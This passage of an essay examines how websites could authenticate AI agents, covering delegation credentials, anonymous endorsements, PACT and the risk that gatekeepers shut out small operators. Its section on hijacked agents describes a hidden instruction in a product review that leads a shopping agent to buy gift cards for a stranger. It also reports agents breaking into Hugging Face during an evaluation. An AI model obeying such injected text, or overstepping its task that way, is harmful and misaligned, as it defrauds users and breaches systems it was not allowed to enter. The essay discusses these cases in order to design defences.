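A chain of signatures doesn't prove delegation either. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, Alice's agent signs a request and sends it through a remote browser, which adds its own signature. The shop can see that the browser forwarded the request, but it can't tell whether Alice's agent authorized the browser to act on its behalf.

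A delegation credential could stop the password tester without burdening the shoe buyer much. The tester can authorize an agent to use the tester's own account, but would need each owner's permission to use anyone else's. Because the shop would be asking for evidence that only the account's owner should have, the check wouldn't need to cost the thief more than the $2 an account is worth to them.

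That evidence is only as reliable as the process for granting permission. If a password is enough, a thief who has the victim's password can create a delegation in the victim's name. Asking for confirmation on the user's phone would make this harder, though it would take the user a few seconds. It wouldn't hinder a scraper that reads public pages, because the scraper can truthfully present a delegation from its own operator.

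Payment companies are developing credentials of this kind for purchases. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol combines an agent's signature with information about the customer and the intended purchase. Cloudflare worked with Visa and Mastercard on agent verification, and in Cloudflare's announcement (2025), Visa's Jack Forestell said that merchants shouldn't have to choose between blocking bots and serving customers. A credential that names the customer and the purchase could help merchants do both, but only if they can rely on the company that issued it.

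For other websites, this work is at an earlier stage. In November 2026, Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* introduced a coalition on trusted delegation, which plans to take its proposals to standards bodies. Rijo notes that Cloudflare hasn't named the members. Loosemore warns that some agents run in a customer's ordinary browser and may look exactly like the customer, so a shop wouldn't know to ask them for a credential.

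### Limits without a name

Delegation credentials could let shops and platforms follow a person from site to site. Even a key tied to one person could allow this, so Meunier and Major suggest tying keys to a company, a role or a type of bot instead. But that makes it harder for a site to hold the person responsible.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system in which a site learns that somebody has vetted an agent, but not which agent it is. An organization called an anchor checks the operator and issues an endorsement. The agent then gives the site a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the agent holds a valid endorsement without revealing anything else.

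The proof also contains a number that stays the same for one endorsement, one site and one period, such as a day. The number differs between sites, so they can't use it to track the agent. If the agent tries to use the endorsement twice at one site on the same day, the site sees the same number again and can refuse. Otherwise, the site issues a credential that allows a limited number of requests.

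The site can't block a particular agent next time or check what it did on earlier visits. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that credential stuffing becomes harder to detect. In terms of the reputation rule, an agent loses nothing by misbehaving, so deterrence has to come from the price of the endorsement and the limit on requests.

Suppose an endorsement costs $100 and lasts a year, and each site allows its holder 20 requests a day. An operator who uses it at only one shop gets 7,300 requests, which bring in $73 if each is worth a cent, so the operator loses money. This is true for the scraper and for a password tester who gets into an account worth $2 once in every 200 attempts. But the same endorsement works at every site that accepts it, and at 100 such sites the requests would bring in $7,300.

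In June 2026, Google, Shopify and browser makers backed PACT, a related protocol from Cloudflare, according to *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026). *Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins, 2026) says PACT aims to verify legitimate access by both people and AI agents. Rescorla and Barnes connect their design to a proposal called Private Access Control Tokens, which appears to be the origin of PACT. If PACT uses the same kind of credential, it too can make abuse expensive by charging for endorsements and limiting their use.

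An anonymous system could also punish misconduct if each visit used up part of an agent's credential and the site returned that part only after good behavior, like a small deposit. This would fail if the site noticed the abuse only after returning that part.

Friedman and Resnick suggest another compromise. An intermediary gives each person only one name per community and can't connect that name to the person. A shop could then keep a record of "customer 418" without knowing who that is, and a cheat couldn't start again as customer 419. This gives customers less privacy than the scheme by Rescorla and Barnes, because the shop can link one customer's visits, but it lets the shop penalize misconduct.

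### When an admitted agent goes wrong

A hijacked agent can have a valid signature, a genuine delegation and an excellent record. Suppose the shoe buyer's agent reads a product review that contains hidden instructions to buy gift cards and email the codes to a stranger. If the agent obeys, it does so after passing every entry check, and its requests still carry the platform's signature.

The reputation rule doesn't deter the attacker who wrote the review, because the attacker gains from the theft while the user or the platform loses reputation. The penalty can still encourage the platform to make its agents harder to hijack, but the attacker can move on to another platform's agents without penalty.

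Limits on what an agent can do reduce the damage even if nobody detects the hijacking. Suppose hostile text takes over one visit in 1,000 and the agent can spend up to $5,000. The average loss could reach $5 per visit, more than the $2 the shop earns from an authorized agent. A $130 limit would cap the average loss at 13 cents. A rule allowing only running shoes would also block the gift cards, but hostile text could still lead the agent to buy an overpriced pair. Loosemore recommends asking the person to confirm unusual or irreversible actions, and giving them a receipt and a way to undo mistakes.

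An agent can also depart from its task without reading any hostile text. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that the independent evaluator METR examined in August. Checking the operator's identity wouldn't reveal such a departure in advance, because the operator may not expect it.

A good record becomes less informative when a platform changes its model. In Anthropic's simulated task, for instance, one model took severely harmful actions much more often than another. A platform could switch between two such models while keeping the same directory and signature. Unless the platform told the shop, the shop would keep trusting a record based on the previous model's behavior.

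### Could gatekeepers shut out small operators?

If an identity must be hard to obtain to deter abuse, whoever sets the requirements can also exclude honest operators. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare's program is centralized and requires operators to apply, follow its policies and generate enough traffic. Cloudflare can also remove a bot from its list if the bot starts sending little or no traffic.

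A minimum volume of traffic may help Cloudflare decide which bots are worth reviewing, but a large scraper can meet that minimum more easily than a small honest operator can. Used alone, the minimum could admit the scraper and exclude the shoe buyer's agent. Cloudflare therefore has to rely on its review to separate authorized agents from adversarial ones. Lee's *The age of agents* describes Cloudflare's program as vetting bots that are open about who they are and what they do.

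Defenders of Web Bot Auth can reply that nobody needs Cloudflare's approval to publish a key, and that any site can check a signature itself. The specification doesn't require an operator and a site to have a previous relationship, and it gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests worse. The working group's charter also commits the group to considering the effects on the openness of the web.

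The reply is right about the protocol but less convincing about how sites would use it. Many sites would rather rely on Cloudflare's list than judge every new operator themselves, so an operator that Cloudflare rejects could lose access to all of them even though its signatures are valid. As more authorized agents sign and register, adversarial agents make up a larger share of those that haven't, which gives sites more reason to block the whole group.

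Anonymous credentials prevent a site from singling out one operator, but the anchor can still refuse to endorse that operator. Rescorla and Barnes suggest having several independent anchors, much as several organizations issue the certificates that secure websites. They expect that bot operators wouldn't find it worthwhile to register with a small site acting as its own anchor, but might register with a large network that serves many sites. That would favor companies such as Cloudflare.

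Small operators would be at a disadvantage even if anchors competed. A fixed-price endorsement, like the $5 credential, costs occasional visitors the most per visit. A small operator could join a platform and share its endorsement, but it would depend on the platform's rules and the conduct of the platform's other customers.

A shop can reduce this disadvantage by requiring hard-to-get credentials only when an agent tries to do something risky. An unknown agent could still read product pages slowly, and an operator that can afford it could put down a refundable deposit instead of getting the endorsement. A rejection by one gatekeeper would then no longer shut a small operator out completely, though large platforms would still have an advantage.
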